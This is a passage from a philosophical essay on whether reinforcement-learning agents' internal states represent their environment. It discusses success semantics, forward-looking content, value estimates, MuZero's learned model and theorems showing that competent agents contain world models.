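Nanay concludes that success semantics fails for beliefs in general and applies it only to "pragmatic representations", the states that immediately precede and guide an action. To pick up an apple, for instance, a person has to represent its position, size and weight. Nanay thinks these representations are not beliefs because they can change while all of the person's beliefs stay the same. For example, someone who has practised throwing a ball into a basket while wearing distorting goggles will miss at first after taking them off, then gradually improve, without changing their beliefs about where the basket is.

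Nanay also weakens the link between correctness and success. A correct pragmatic representation only has to make the action more likely to succeed, though it must do so regardless of what else is in the agent's mind. An apple that explodes when touched is therefore not a counterexample, because an action can fail even when the representation guiding it is correct.

This version suits H because H leads directly to movement, but it leaves H with more than one possible content. Food to the right raises the probability that going right succeeds from 0 to 1. A visible green door also raises that probability, because over the 1,000 training episodes food lay to the right 96% of the time when the door was visible and 4% of the time when it was not.

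González de Prado Salas makes the same objection with a frog that aims its tongue at a fly. The shot is more likely to succeed if the fly is exactly where the frog represents it to be, but also if the fly is anywhere on that side of the frog, or in the Northern Hemisphere with the frog. Success is also more likely if the fly is slightly to the right of the target than if it could be anywhere else in the universe, because the tongue might drift. But the frog cannot correctly represent the fly as being both at the target and slightly to the right of it.

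We might take a state's content to be the condition that most raises the probability of success, which would favour food over the door in the corridor. González de Prado Salas replies that this often gives the frog's state too much content. A frog may represent a fly only as being somewhere in a region and aim at the middle. Success is then more likely if the fly is exactly in the middle, although the frog does not represent it as being there. Success is more likely still if no gust of wind or falling leaf interferes, so the content would again have to rule out an endless list of obstacles.

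These objections have less force when a state is about the action itself. González de Prado Salas allows that success conditions could give the content of a representation such as "that glass affords my drinking from it", since this representation is false exactly when the attempt to drink fails. An estimate of an action's value is similar because it is about what the action will bring, not directly about the surroundings. Success semantics may therefore be more plausible for value estimates than for the units that detect doors and walls.

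### Reward instead of accuracy

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue that this orientation towards action is typical of reinforcement learning in general. They hold that the agent's states serve to find opportunities for successful action and are judged by reward, not accuracy. Reward also depends on the agent. Sugar usually rewards a capuchin monkey but not a cat, and neither animal is mistaken. Rusanen and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether a reward signal is really about glucose or grapefruit.

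Their evidence includes MuZero (Schrittwieser et al., 2019), which plans with hidden states that it learns by predicting its policy, values and rewards. Its training does not require these states to match the true state of the environment or to contain enough information to reconstruct its observations. Schrittwieser and colleagues say the states are "free to represent the environment in whatever way is relevant" to reward.

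Such states may still be true or false. Natural selection does not reward accuracy itself, but accurate perception often helps animals reproduce. An agent may likewise earn more reward because some of its states are accurate. An agent trained for reward can ignore whatever does not matter to its task, such as the colour of the corridor's ceiling, but it can still be wrong about things that do matter.

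Rusanen and colleagues also claim that a forward model, another name for a transition model, represents future states of what they call the synthetic environment. This is the "environment" in the technical sense used in reinforcement learning, the formally specified set of states that the algorithm interacts with. The synthetic environment may in turn represent the physical world, but they deny that the forward model then does so as well, because representation is not transitive. On this view, the forward model of a robot that picks up leaves is not about hands or leaves.

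The claim is most natural when the environment is a simulator. If the corridor exists only in a computer program, the door's position is a number in that program's memory, and there is no physical corridor for a forward model to be about. The model's predictions can still be false, for example if it predicts that the door will open and the simulator keeps it shut. The agent can be wrong about the environment because the environment is separate from it, although someone programmed it.

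When a robot's hand closes on a leaf, the leaf's actual weight and friction, not a program, determine what the cameras will show. The designers may have specified a state space with variables for the leaf's position and size. If those variables describe the real leaf, a prediction about them seems to be a prediction about the leaf. But if they are only numbers inside the robot, a prediction could match them perfectly while the hand misses the leaf. Rusanen and colleagues accept that success in physical tasks often requires "sufficient correspondence" between the synthetic and the physical environment, but they add that this correspondence can arise without representation, for instance if feedback from the world merely adjusts the algorithm's parameters.

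Engineers often train a robot in a simulator before using it in the physical world. Suppose simulated leaves are less slippery than real ones, and the hand drops the first real leaf it picks up. If the forward model is about the simulator, its prediction was not wrong, and the engineers used the model in the wrong place. If it is about whatever the hand is now handling, its prediction was false. Teleosemantics supports the view that the model is about the simulator if all the training took place there. Success semantics supports the view that it is about the real leaf, because the success of the grasp depends on that leaf.

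### The enactivist challenge

Rusanen and colleagues wrote against radical enactivism, which Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend. Hutto and Myin hold that a person who chases and grasps a swirling leaf directs their actions at the leaf without representing it. They argue that nobody has satisfactorily explained how states with content could drive action, and they would instead explain action by the reactivation and re-enactment of earlier responses.

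An enactivist would see no need to attribute content to the corridor agent. Past rewards produced a network that goes right when a green door is in view, and this seems to explain everything the agent does. Rusanen and colleagues accept that such simple responses may be enough for a fly, but argue that humans must also combine information from several senses, coordinate their eyes and limbs, and evaluate things they have never tried. This argument applies best to model-based agents. When such an agent compares two untried routes, its choice depends on states that stand in for the results of each, and at least one of those results will never happen.

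Rusanen and colleagues also accuse enactivists of modelling all representation on "fly detectors", cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark things moving in front of it. Value estimates and forward models don't fit this picture because they concern the future, so arguments against fly detectors may not automatically apply to them. But enactivists can still ask what makes such a state about a possible future, and not just a cause of the next step in the computation. Rusanen and colleagues themselves say that no appropriate philosophical account of these representations exists yet.

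### Buckner's forward-looking theory

Buckner proposes that, in agents that learn by prediction, a state's content is the property of the environment that properly functioning error correction would probably make the state indicate better than it does now, "if it is revised at all". Content therefore depends on how further learning would change what the state indicates.

An animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When they fail to appear, it gives more weight to quacking in future. The animal can detect the mistake without a teacher by comparing its predictions with what it senses next. Buckner uses this to answer the charge of circularity. Detecting an error requires only current predictions and current input, so the system does not need to know already what its state is about. A revision can also be a mistake, but bad revisions lead to more errors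 and so tend not to last.

This allows a learner to have a concept before mastering it. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a "big kitty". On the forward-looking theory, her state already meant "cat", and so she was wrong, because children who discover this mistake reliably learn to tell cats from tigers.

The theory also suggests an experiment, because an agent that represents something more than a fixed list of cues should be able to connect new cues to it. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) tested this with ravens, which hide food and guard it more carefully when another raven is watching. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole and steal food they had seen an experimenter hide. Later they hid food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when a rival could see them, although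 no rival was in view and they had never hidden food near a peephole. Buckner concludes that the ravens represented seeing, not merely the direction of another bird's gaze.

Suppose the corridor agent continues to learn, and food has a smell that the agent can detect but has so far ignored. Using the smell would prevent the failures in the episodes with a door and no food, so training would tend to make H respond to the smell and track food better. By Buckner's definition, H meant food to the right all along and was wrong in those 20 episodes. If there is no smell or other useful cue, training cannot make H track food any better, and the definition does not clearly give H this content. Under this definition, what H means therefore depends partly on cues the agent has never used.

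Buckner does not think that simple reinforcement is enough for forward-looking content. On his account, such content requires a learner that predicts its own inputs and revises its states when the predictions fail. A corridor agent that learns value estimates predicts only its reward and corrects that prediction, and it is unclear whether this is enough. An agent that also learned to predict its next image would be a better candidate, since it could expect to see food behind the door and register an error when it saw none.

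Buckner denies forward-looking content to frogs if they would keep snapping at pellets forever, whatever the results. A corridor agent with frozen weights would likewise keep approaching green doors even if food never lay near one again. On Buckner's account, it would therefore lose its forward-looking content when engineers stopped the training, although H and its connections would be the same as a moment before. For Dretske, by contrast, the end of learning helps settle what a state means.

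Buckner bases content on the error correction that a creature can actually perform. H would still improve if training resumed, but this does not count because a frozen agent cannot restart its own training. A frozen recurrent network is a less clear case because it may be able to store the fact that a door led nowhere and avoid that door for the rest of the episode. This is a form of error correction, and Buckner's definition does not require it to happen in the weights.

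### Whether a value estimate describes or instructs

Millikan (1995) distinguishes directive from descriptive content with the example of a piece of paper that can be either a shopping list (directive) or an inventory (descriptive). If the paper does not match what is in the bag, the error is in the bag's contents when the paper is a shopping list, and in the paper when it is an inventory.

Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, observes that philosophers have paid little attention to how to distinguish directive from descriptive content. It is unclear what makes a state an instruction to perform an action rather than a description of the action's value. Many reinforcement-learning agents contain states that seem to fit both. Suppose that the corridor agent works by comparing value estimates and that, when the door is visible, its estimate for going right is 0.96. That estimate could mean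 that going right has an expected reward of 0.96, or it could mean "go right".

During training, an agent's estimate of the reward for an action behaves like a description, because the learning rule changes the estimate when the reward differs from it. Treating the estimates as instructions would not explain why their exact size matters. If someone added 10 to every estimate, the agent would still choose the same actions, because it picks the action with the highest estimate. But as descriptions, the estimates would all be wrong by 10, and further training would gradually correct them. An agent that is no longer learning and simply picks the highest estimate would not respond to this error, so there is less reason to say that its estimates describe exact rewards.

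The instruction is easier to find when the agent has a separate policy. In an actor-critic system, the critic estimates values and the actor chooses actions, so the critic's output can naturally be read as a description and the actor's as a directive. An agent that only compares value estimates has no such division. Even in that agent, an estimate for going left that is too low for the action to be chosen is not an instruction to act, though it can still be accurate or inaccurate.

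In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) counts a state as a directive only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours and makes a specific contribution to that outcome. For example, activity in the premotor cortex can lead to a successful grasp with different fingers and from different starting positions, depending on the object. Saying that this activity represents grasping is helpful because the outcome stays the same while the movements vary. A nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger, because its effect has a straightforward causal explanation. Brain activity that maintains balance helps a person to throw a ball, but it does not represent throwing because its contribution is not specific to throwing.

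On this account, H in the simple corridor agent is a trigger, so its content cannot be "go right". In a legged robot, H might produce different leg movements on different floors that all move the robot right. H could then be a directive to go right. A goal input that leads an agent to food by whatever route is open is an even better candidate for a directive, with the content "get to the food".

### What a reward prediction error is about

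The learning rule adjusts value estimates using the reward prediction error. de Font Reaulx writes this error as δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s), where r is the reward, V(s) is the estimated value of the state the agent was in, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. In one example, a mouse hears a sound and then receives cheese worth a reward of 1. The sound's estimated value starts at 0, so δ is 1 and the estimate rises. In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague linked the reward prediction error to the activity of dopamine cells in the brain.

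Shea argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) that these signals are about other representations. A signal passes Shea's test if the condition under which it is correct concerns the content of another representation. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains that Shea's account is based on actor-critic systems. The critic estimates the reward to expect from a behaviour, and the error signal indicates that this estimate is inaccurate. If this is right, even a simple model-free agent can represent something about its own representations without a concept of representation, as long as it has a signal whose function is to carry information about an estimate.

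The corridor agent shows how closely the two contents depend on each other. Suppose its estimate for going right has settled at 0.96, the true average when the door is visible. The error is +0.04 in the 480 episodes with food and −0.96 in the 20 without. If the estimate describes the average, it is exactly right, and every signal that it is too low or too high is false. If it predicts the reward in the present episode, it is always wrong, because that reward is either 0 or 1, and every error signal is correct.

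The signal may instead have directive content, such as "raise the estimate" or "lower it". The learning rule then moves the estimate part of the way in the direction instructed. Over the 500 episodes, the upward and downward errors cancel, because 480 × 0.04 and 20 × 0.96 both equal 19.2. This reading explains why the estimate stays near 0.96 without treating every signal as a false report, but the instruction is still about another of the agent's own states.

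### Values in the division of possibilities

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of what humans value lies in how they divide up the possibilities before they evaluate them. On this view, rewards and value estimates, which seem the natural places to look for an agent's values, give an incomplete account of what humans value. Rewards would correspond to what is good in itself, and value estimates would include what is good as a means.

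Aronowitz imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and has become an atheist. Her conscious thoughts, feelings and choices fit a secular life. Yet she still asks whether to have meat or dairy when she plans lunch, and still separates Shabbat from the other days when she plans her week. Someone who asked instead whether to have spicy food might choose a different meal. In reinforcement-learning terms, Masha has kept an old state space, the set of situations and actions to which an agent assigns values.

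An artificial agent need not be like this. Aronowitz describes an agent that must escape from hedge mazes. Its designers choose the reward first and can then look for the simplified representation c with the highest value of U(π_c) − C(c), where U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the agent can make with c, and C(c) is a penalty for the computation that c requires. An agent that walks through the maze may need only a floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs their height. An observer could guess each agent's task from its state space, but the state space only reflects values that the reward has already fixed.

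Aronowitz rejects this explanation for humans. People divide events partly according to their language, culture and past, and they do not recalculate these divisions whenever their values change. For example, native French speakers are more likely than native German speakers to mark a new event in a video when something changes direction. Aronowitz concludes that state spaces are part of human valuing.

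The corridor agent is closer to the maze agent, since the reward for food led it to distinguish green doors from everything else. But suppose engineers later retrain it to look for water, which may be near a door of any colour, and the network still treats green doors as a separate category. The new reward would not explain this category, and a researcher who looked only at the agent's current rewards and value estimates would miss this trace of its earlier goal.

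## What makes an internal state a model of the environment

An agent can represent a green door without having a model of the corridor. We call subway maps, weather simulations and a planning agent's predictions models, but it is not obvious what distinguishes them from other representations. Butlin compares two answers in *Cognitive Models Are Distinguished by Content, Not Format* (2022). On the format conception, which most philosophers favour, a model is a structural representation, meaning that relations among its parts stand for relations among things in the world. On the content conception, which Butlin draws from artificial intelligence and defends, a model can have any format and is distinguished by what it represents. On this view, a reinforcement-learning agent's model mainly represents how the environment changes in response to actions.

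### Structure and its use

On a subway map, a line joins two dots if a track joins the two stations. Mathematicians call this kind of match a homomorphism. A function h that assigns a part of the model to each thing in the world is a homomorphism if, whenever two things a and b stand in some relation R, h(a) and h(b) stand in a corresponding relation S. Several things can share one part, which allows a model to leave out detail. For example, all the entrances to a station share a single dot.

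The same idea applies to an environment that changes. Let T(w, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state w, and let G be the model's version of T. The model matches the environment if h(T(w, a)) = G(h(w), a). Taking the action in the environment and then using h to map the new state into the model gives the same result as mapping w into the model first and then applying G.

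Matches between relations among an agent's internal states and relations in its environment are too common to be enough for representation. If no two bricks in a wall of 1,000 weigh the same and no two fans in a crowd of 1,000 are equally tall, we can pair the lightest brick with the shortest fan, the next lightest with the next shortest, and so on. "Heavier than" then matches "taller than" for all 499,500 pairs of bricks, but the wall does not represent the crowd. A network with thousands of units has so many relations among them that some will match almost anything.

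Defenders of the format conception therefore also require the system to use the relations. Honeybee dances fail this requirement. A bee that has found flowers dances at an angle that indicates their direction and for a time that indicates their distance, so the relations between dances match the relations between places. But a bee that follows a dance flies to the indicated place without comparing that dance with others. Each dance may represent a place, but the dances together are not a structural representation of the countryside, because no bee uses the relations between them. A rat's place cells, which are active in particular locations, are a better candidate. If cells for neighbouring places activate one another and the rat uses these links to work out a route, it is using the relations between the cells.

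### A model in a lookup table

Butlin's argument for the content conception relies on model-based algorithms that store their model in a lookup table. Suppose the corridor has five squares and the agent can go left or right. The table then has ten rows, one of which pairs "square 2, right" with "square 3, reward 0". To plan, the algorithm reads this row, then a row for square 3, and continues until it finds food. We could shuffle the rows without changing the plan, so their arrangement does not mirror the corridor. Yet this is a standard example of a model-based agent. If someone blocks the way from square 3 to square 4, the agent can correct one row and immediately plan differently.

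A value table for the same corridor also has ten rows, but it pairs "square 2, right" with an expected reward. The two tables have the same format but only one is a model, which suggests that content makes the difference. The content conception also allows for models that researchers recover from a policy or find inside a model-free network.

A defender of the format conception can reply that the table does have structure. The row for "square 2, right" lists square 3, and the planner uses that entry to find which rows to read next. These links between rows match the connections between squares. Shuffling the rows preserves the links, just as redrawing a subway map with different distances preserves its connections.

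This is a good reply for agents that plan several steps ahead. But an agent might look only one step ahead, comparing the two rows for its current square and using each row on its own, as bees use their dances. On the format conception, this agent has no model, but the same table becomes a model once the agent looks two steps ahead. The reply may also count too much as structural. A list of sentences such as "going right from square 2 leads to square 3" contains the same links, and the format conception was supposed to distinguish maps from lists of sentences.

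Format affects which mistakes an agent can make, even if it does not determine what counts as a model. The table can put square 3 immediately to the right of square 2 and square 5 immediately to the left of square 3. A map of the corridor drawn as a single line cannot contain this contradiction. An agent that uses such a map learns the way back whenever it learns the way there.

### A definition for trained networks

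For networks whose designers did not build in a model, Li and colleagues base their state-only definition of a world model on homomorphism. An observation function α, such as a camera, turns the state of the world w into the network's input, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations. The world model M is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot vacuum cleaner's place on a floor plan. The activations contain M if there are simple functions φ and g such that φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))). That is, describing the world directly (φ) gives the same result as letting the network observe it and reading the description off its activations (g). The two sides need to agree only approximately.

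The functions have to be simple because a complicated g could compute the description itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers often require g to be linear, meaning a weighted sum of activations. Simplicity is harder to define for φ, because nobody has a mathematical description of an environment such as a living room. Li and colleagues suggest allowing any description that people can understand.

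They do not treat perfect behaviour as sufficient evidence of a model. A program could output the correct tic-tac-toe board for any sequence of moves by looking the sequence up in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Their view differs here from the content conception, because the table does contain the result of every possible move. The corridor table is easier to accept as part of a model because the algorithm that uses it keeps track of the agent's position, whereas the tic-tac-toe program goes straight from the moves to the board.

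Some networks would satisfy the definition trivially, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute M directly from the input. Suppose M is whether the green door is in view. Adding up the green in the corridor agent's image might be enough to tell, in which case H does not contain a learned world model. A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function could compute M from the output. H also fails this condition if the agent goes right only when it sees the door, because its movements then give the same information. The robot vacuum cleaner's internal state is more likely to meet both conditions, because a weighted sum of pixels is unlikely to give its place on the floor plan, and it may send the same motor command in many different places.

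The "learned" condition can be hard to meet. A theorem by Floris Takens implies that a long enough series of readings from a physical system usually already contains the system's hidden variables, so a network that receives the series may only seem to have inferred them. For a pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and a speed, five successive readings of one quantity are generally enough. To test whether the network meets the condition, researchers can replace f₁ with a random function and see whether an equally simple g can still recover M.

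A world model may also have no effect on what the network does. A "causal" world model must help determine some aspect of the output. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. When researchers fixed the unit's activity at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. The unit does not determine each character, so this world model is causal but incomplete. A world model may also be "local", meaning that it works only for some situations. Li and colleagues doubt that researchers will find anything more than local world models in general-purpose systems.

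H meets the causal condition because it makes the agent go right, but this does not determine what H represents. Researchers choose φ, and several choices fit. If φ specifies whether the door is in view, H matches it in all 1,000 training episodes. If φ specifies whether food lies to the right, H matches it in 960, which may well count as a good approximation. Researchers can use the definition to test whether a proposed content is present in a network, but not to choose among the contents that pass.

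### Models trained only to predict value

Even when designers build in a model, it may be unclear what the model represents. They can train it to predict the next observation or only what matters for reward. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of models that capture only what matters for planning with values.

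Let v be a function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of its value. For a policy π, the Bellman operator T_π turns v into a new function:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

Here E is the expected value, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many planning algorithms apply this operator repeatedly. A model has its own version of the operator that uses the model's predicted rewards and next states. A model is value equivalent to the environment for a given set of policies and functions if the two versions give the same result for all of them.

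A model can pass this test and still be wrong about much of the environment. In an environment with ten states and two actions, the dynamics consist of 200 probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state. Matching a single function for both actions gives 20 equations, which leaves most of the probabilities free to vary. Ten independent functions give 200 equations, and only the true dynamics satisfy them all. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only a perfect model remains.

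An agent can plan well with an incomplete model of its environment. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that every policy have the same value in the model as in the environment. Several models may meet this requirement, and the best policy in any of them is also the best in the environment. These models can differ in anything that never affects reward, such as the background of an image. Under mild assumptions, training MuZero reduces an upper bound on its model's error by this standard.

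An agent's goal determines what matters for reward, as in Aronowitz's hedge mazes. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, argue that an agent's descriptions and evaluations of the world develop together from its goal. For example, someone who wants coffee on the way to a park must distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. But Amir and colleagues also assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which it uses to predict what it would observe. The agent's goal determines how it groups the routes but doesn't change which ones pass the café.

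### Predicting an average that never happens

Suppose an action leads with equal chance to state A, which is worth 1, or state B, which is worth 0. There is no reward on the way and no discounting. The agent's model predicts that the action always leads to state C, which is worth 0.5. The true expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so the model gives the right value, but the next state it predicts is always wrong.

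A model with no randomness can be good enough for some purposes, even in a random environment. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that it can still give correct one-step values. *λ-models* (2023) treats this as an advantage over methods such as Dreamer, which have to model the whole distribution of possible next states.

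Training can even favour the false model. Suppose it draws one outcome from the model and one from the environment, then penalises the squared difference between their values. A model with the true odds predicts A or B at random, so its prediction differs from the actual outcome half the time, and its average penalty is 0.5. The model that always predicts C is off by 0.5 every time, so its penalty is only 0.25. Voelcker and colleagues show that the extra penalty comes from the variance of the model's predictions, and they propose subtracting this variance. The true model's penalty then also falls to 0.25, so training favours neither model.

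Whether the false model misrepresents the environment depends on what its prediction means. If C is a real place, such as a third room, the natural content is "the agent will be in room C", which is false. But an agent like MuZero predicts a list of numbers that nobody has assigned to any room. If training shaped the list only to give the right value, and the planner uses it only for its value, then Millikan's account suggests the content "the result is worth 0.5 on average", which is true.

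That answer no longer works if the planner also uses C to choose its next move. Suppose the agent moves once more after it arrives. In A, going left earns 1 and going right earns 0, and in B the rewards are reversed. For an agent that always goes left, A is still worth 1 and B is still worth 0. But an agent that checks where it is before moving can earn 1 every time. If the model predicts that either move from C earns 0.5, the agent will reject the action that leads to C in favour of a guaranteed 0.7. The prediction is correct for the policy of always going left, but it leaves out the agent's option to choose its move after seeing whether it is in A or B.

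Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, would judge the model by its adequacy for a purpose rather than its truth or structural similarity to the world. Scientific models often omit or distort things and are still useful. By this standard, the model with C is adequate for an agent that always goes left and inadequate for one that checks first. This seems a fair description, but it does not explain why the model fails the second agent. The obvious explanation is that the action leads to A or B and never to C. Accuracy therefore still helps explain the failure, even if it is not the standard for judging the model.

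### Tests of MuZero's model

MuZero has three learned functions, as Schrittwieser and colleagues set out in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019):

- s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ) turns the observations so far into a hidden state.
- rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) predicts the reward and the next hidden state after an action.
- pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ) gives a policy and a value for a hidden state.

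The agent plans with a tree search, which uses g to extend promising sequences of actions and averages the values it finds along them. The policy from f, called the policy prior, guides the search towards actions to which it gives high probability. Standard training does not compare a predicted hidden state with the one that h would compute from the later observation, so it doesn't directly enforce the match between acting in the world and acting in the model.

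In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model at least gets values right. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. For the agent's own policy, errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew with sequence length, even though no test sequence was longer than those used in training. All three environments were deterministic, so averaging over random outcomes cannot explain the errors.

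The model was worse at evaluating behavior the agent would not normally choose. He et al. tested every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the other two. The model's errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also saved each agent at various points in training and used its model from one point to evaluate its policy from another. Models were most accurate for policies from the same point. In the pole and landing tasks, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This limits what planning can achieve, because searching further will not find a good policy if the model gives it a low value.

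In another test, He and colleagues removed the policy prior and estimated values by trying random actions in the model. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. It worked to some extent in the pole task, but much less well than planning with the true dynamics. With the prior restored, planning did better than the prior alone in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout. The prior seems to limit the effect of the model's errors by keeping the search close to familiar actions. He and colleagues suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the agent a more powerful way to represent its policy and values.

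In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's predicted states by training a decoder to turn its hidden states back into pictures. They trained MuZero on two board games (Go on a small board and Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row) and three Atari games. In the board games, the pictures were accurate for the first few predicted steps but blurry by the twentieth. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from pictures of the current state, before the model had predicted anything.

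These results do not show how much of the board an ordinary MuZero agent would represent. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent, so the training encouraged hidden states that preserved the picture. The agents played about as well as agents without a decoder, but agents with different hidden states can play equally well.

The Gomoku search also contained hidden states that did not correspond to any possible position, because it sometimes placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after someone had won. The decoded pictures of these states were blurry. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already done so, and the predicted value still correctly favoured Black. On average, values stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of the game. If these states describe the board, they describe something that cannot happen, yet they still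 correctly estimate who has won. Value is therefore a better candidate for their content than board position, at least in this part of the search.

MuZero can play well despite these errors partly because tree search averages many values. In Go, some predicted values were too high and others too low, so their average had a smaller error than a single distant prediction. Averaging did not help in Pong, where the errors tended to go in one direction but remained limited in size. More search improved play in both board games, made no difference in Pong, and eventually made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

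### Models of the agent and environment together

An agent's training data depend on its policy as well as its environment, so a model that predicts these data well may not be a model of the environment alone. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model by what they predict. An environment model predicts observations given any future actions. An agent model predicts actions given any future observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when this agent interacts with this environment.

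In each case, Baltieri and colleagues define a state as a set of histories that give the same predictions. Two histories may therefore count as one state in one model and as two in another, which can greatly change a model's size. In their example, the environment contains a hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss, and the other leaves it unchanged. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit.

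Suppose the reading is wrong one time in ten. After a reset and a reading of 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.9. If the agent leaves the bit alone and reads 1 again, the probability rises to about 0.988, and after a third matching reading it is about 0.999. Each further matching reading raises it again, and each new probability gives slightly different predictions, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But if the agent's policy is to leave the bit alone once or twice after each reset and then reset it again, there are at most three readings between resets and at most seven different probabilities, so a finite joint model is enough to predict everything that happens.

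Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation learned from an agent's experience may describe how the agent and environment behave together, without covering what would happen if the agent acted differently. They also show that one can always use this joint model to build a model of the environment restricted to what can occur under the agent's policy. A corridor agent that always goes right when it sees the green door could learn to predict food after seeing the door, without learning that it has to go right to get the food. The prediction would be accurate as long as the policy stayed the same.

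Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of model by changing the policy while keeping the environment the same. A model of the environment should still predict correctly, while a joint model may fail. MuZero's model is more naturally described as a model of the environment, even though it gets less accurate as the policy changes. It takes actions as input and predicts a result for each one, including actions that the agent would never choose, but its predictions are often wrong for unfamiliar actions.

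## Theorems that derive a world model from competence

MuZero has a transition model because its designers gave it one. Several theorems aim to show that any sufficiently competent agent has a model, however it was built and trained. If they succeed, researchers could infer that an agent has a model from what it can do, without examining its internal states. It is less clear whether having a model in the theorems' sense amounts to representing the environment.

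### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps a system in some desired condition, as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. The title suggests that nothing can regulate a system without a model of it.

The theorem itself shows less. Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that it concerns a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Under several strong assumptions, such a regulator has a deterministic policy, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. The policy counts as the model because it pairs each state of the system with an action.

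But a policy can pair every state with the same action. Suppose the food is always at the right-hand end of a corridor. An agent that goes right whatever it sees would always reach the food, and by this standard it would be a model of the corridor. It would be just as much a model of every other corridor with food at the right-hand end, whatever doors those corridors contained.

Later theorems exclude such agents by testing them on many tasks that call for different actions. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), the agent bets on whether certain events will happen, and an explicit condition requires the tests to include enough likely events and enough unlikely ones that the agent cannot do well by always betting the same way.

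### Adapting to a changed environment

A thermostat works only as long as its surroundings stay the same. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines someone connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it would make the room colder whenever the room got cold. A device that kept working after every such change would have to keep track of what affects what.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In their setup, as Levine describes it, the agent's decision affects its score but not the environmental variables that also affect the score. Researchers know how the agent is scored. They change the environment in many ways, such as fixing a variable, flipping its value or hiding it from the agent, and tell the agent about each change. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the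 best possible one. If its regret stays small under all these changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to the score. For an agent with no regret, the model is exact. The theorem holds for almost all environments of this kind. The exceptions involve coincidences such as exact ties.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. Levine's example is a choice between two treatments, where a hidden yes-or-no variable determines which one works. In a similar case, suppose treatment A cures 30% of all patients, and treatment B cures an unknown fraction of the patients for whom the variable is "yes" and none of the others. Researchers set the variable to "yes" for a growing proportion of patients and find that an agent with no regret switches to treatment B when the proportion reaches one half. At that point the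 treatments must be equally good, so half the unknown fraction is 0.3, and the researchers can infer from the agent's choices that the fraction is 0.6.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal. They present their result as an answer to Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal one. Their proof uses a policy and its goals to find a model, whereas planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy.

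The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the environment's full state. Its policy is deterministic and takes a goal and the history so far as input.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may have to either fix a machine through a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

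The agent can be imperfect, within a limit set by its failure rate, δ. For every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The theorem states that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate of every transition probability. To see how, suppose that a stiff door opens with probability P when the agent pushes it. Researchers give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

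- Take action a first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- Take action b first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

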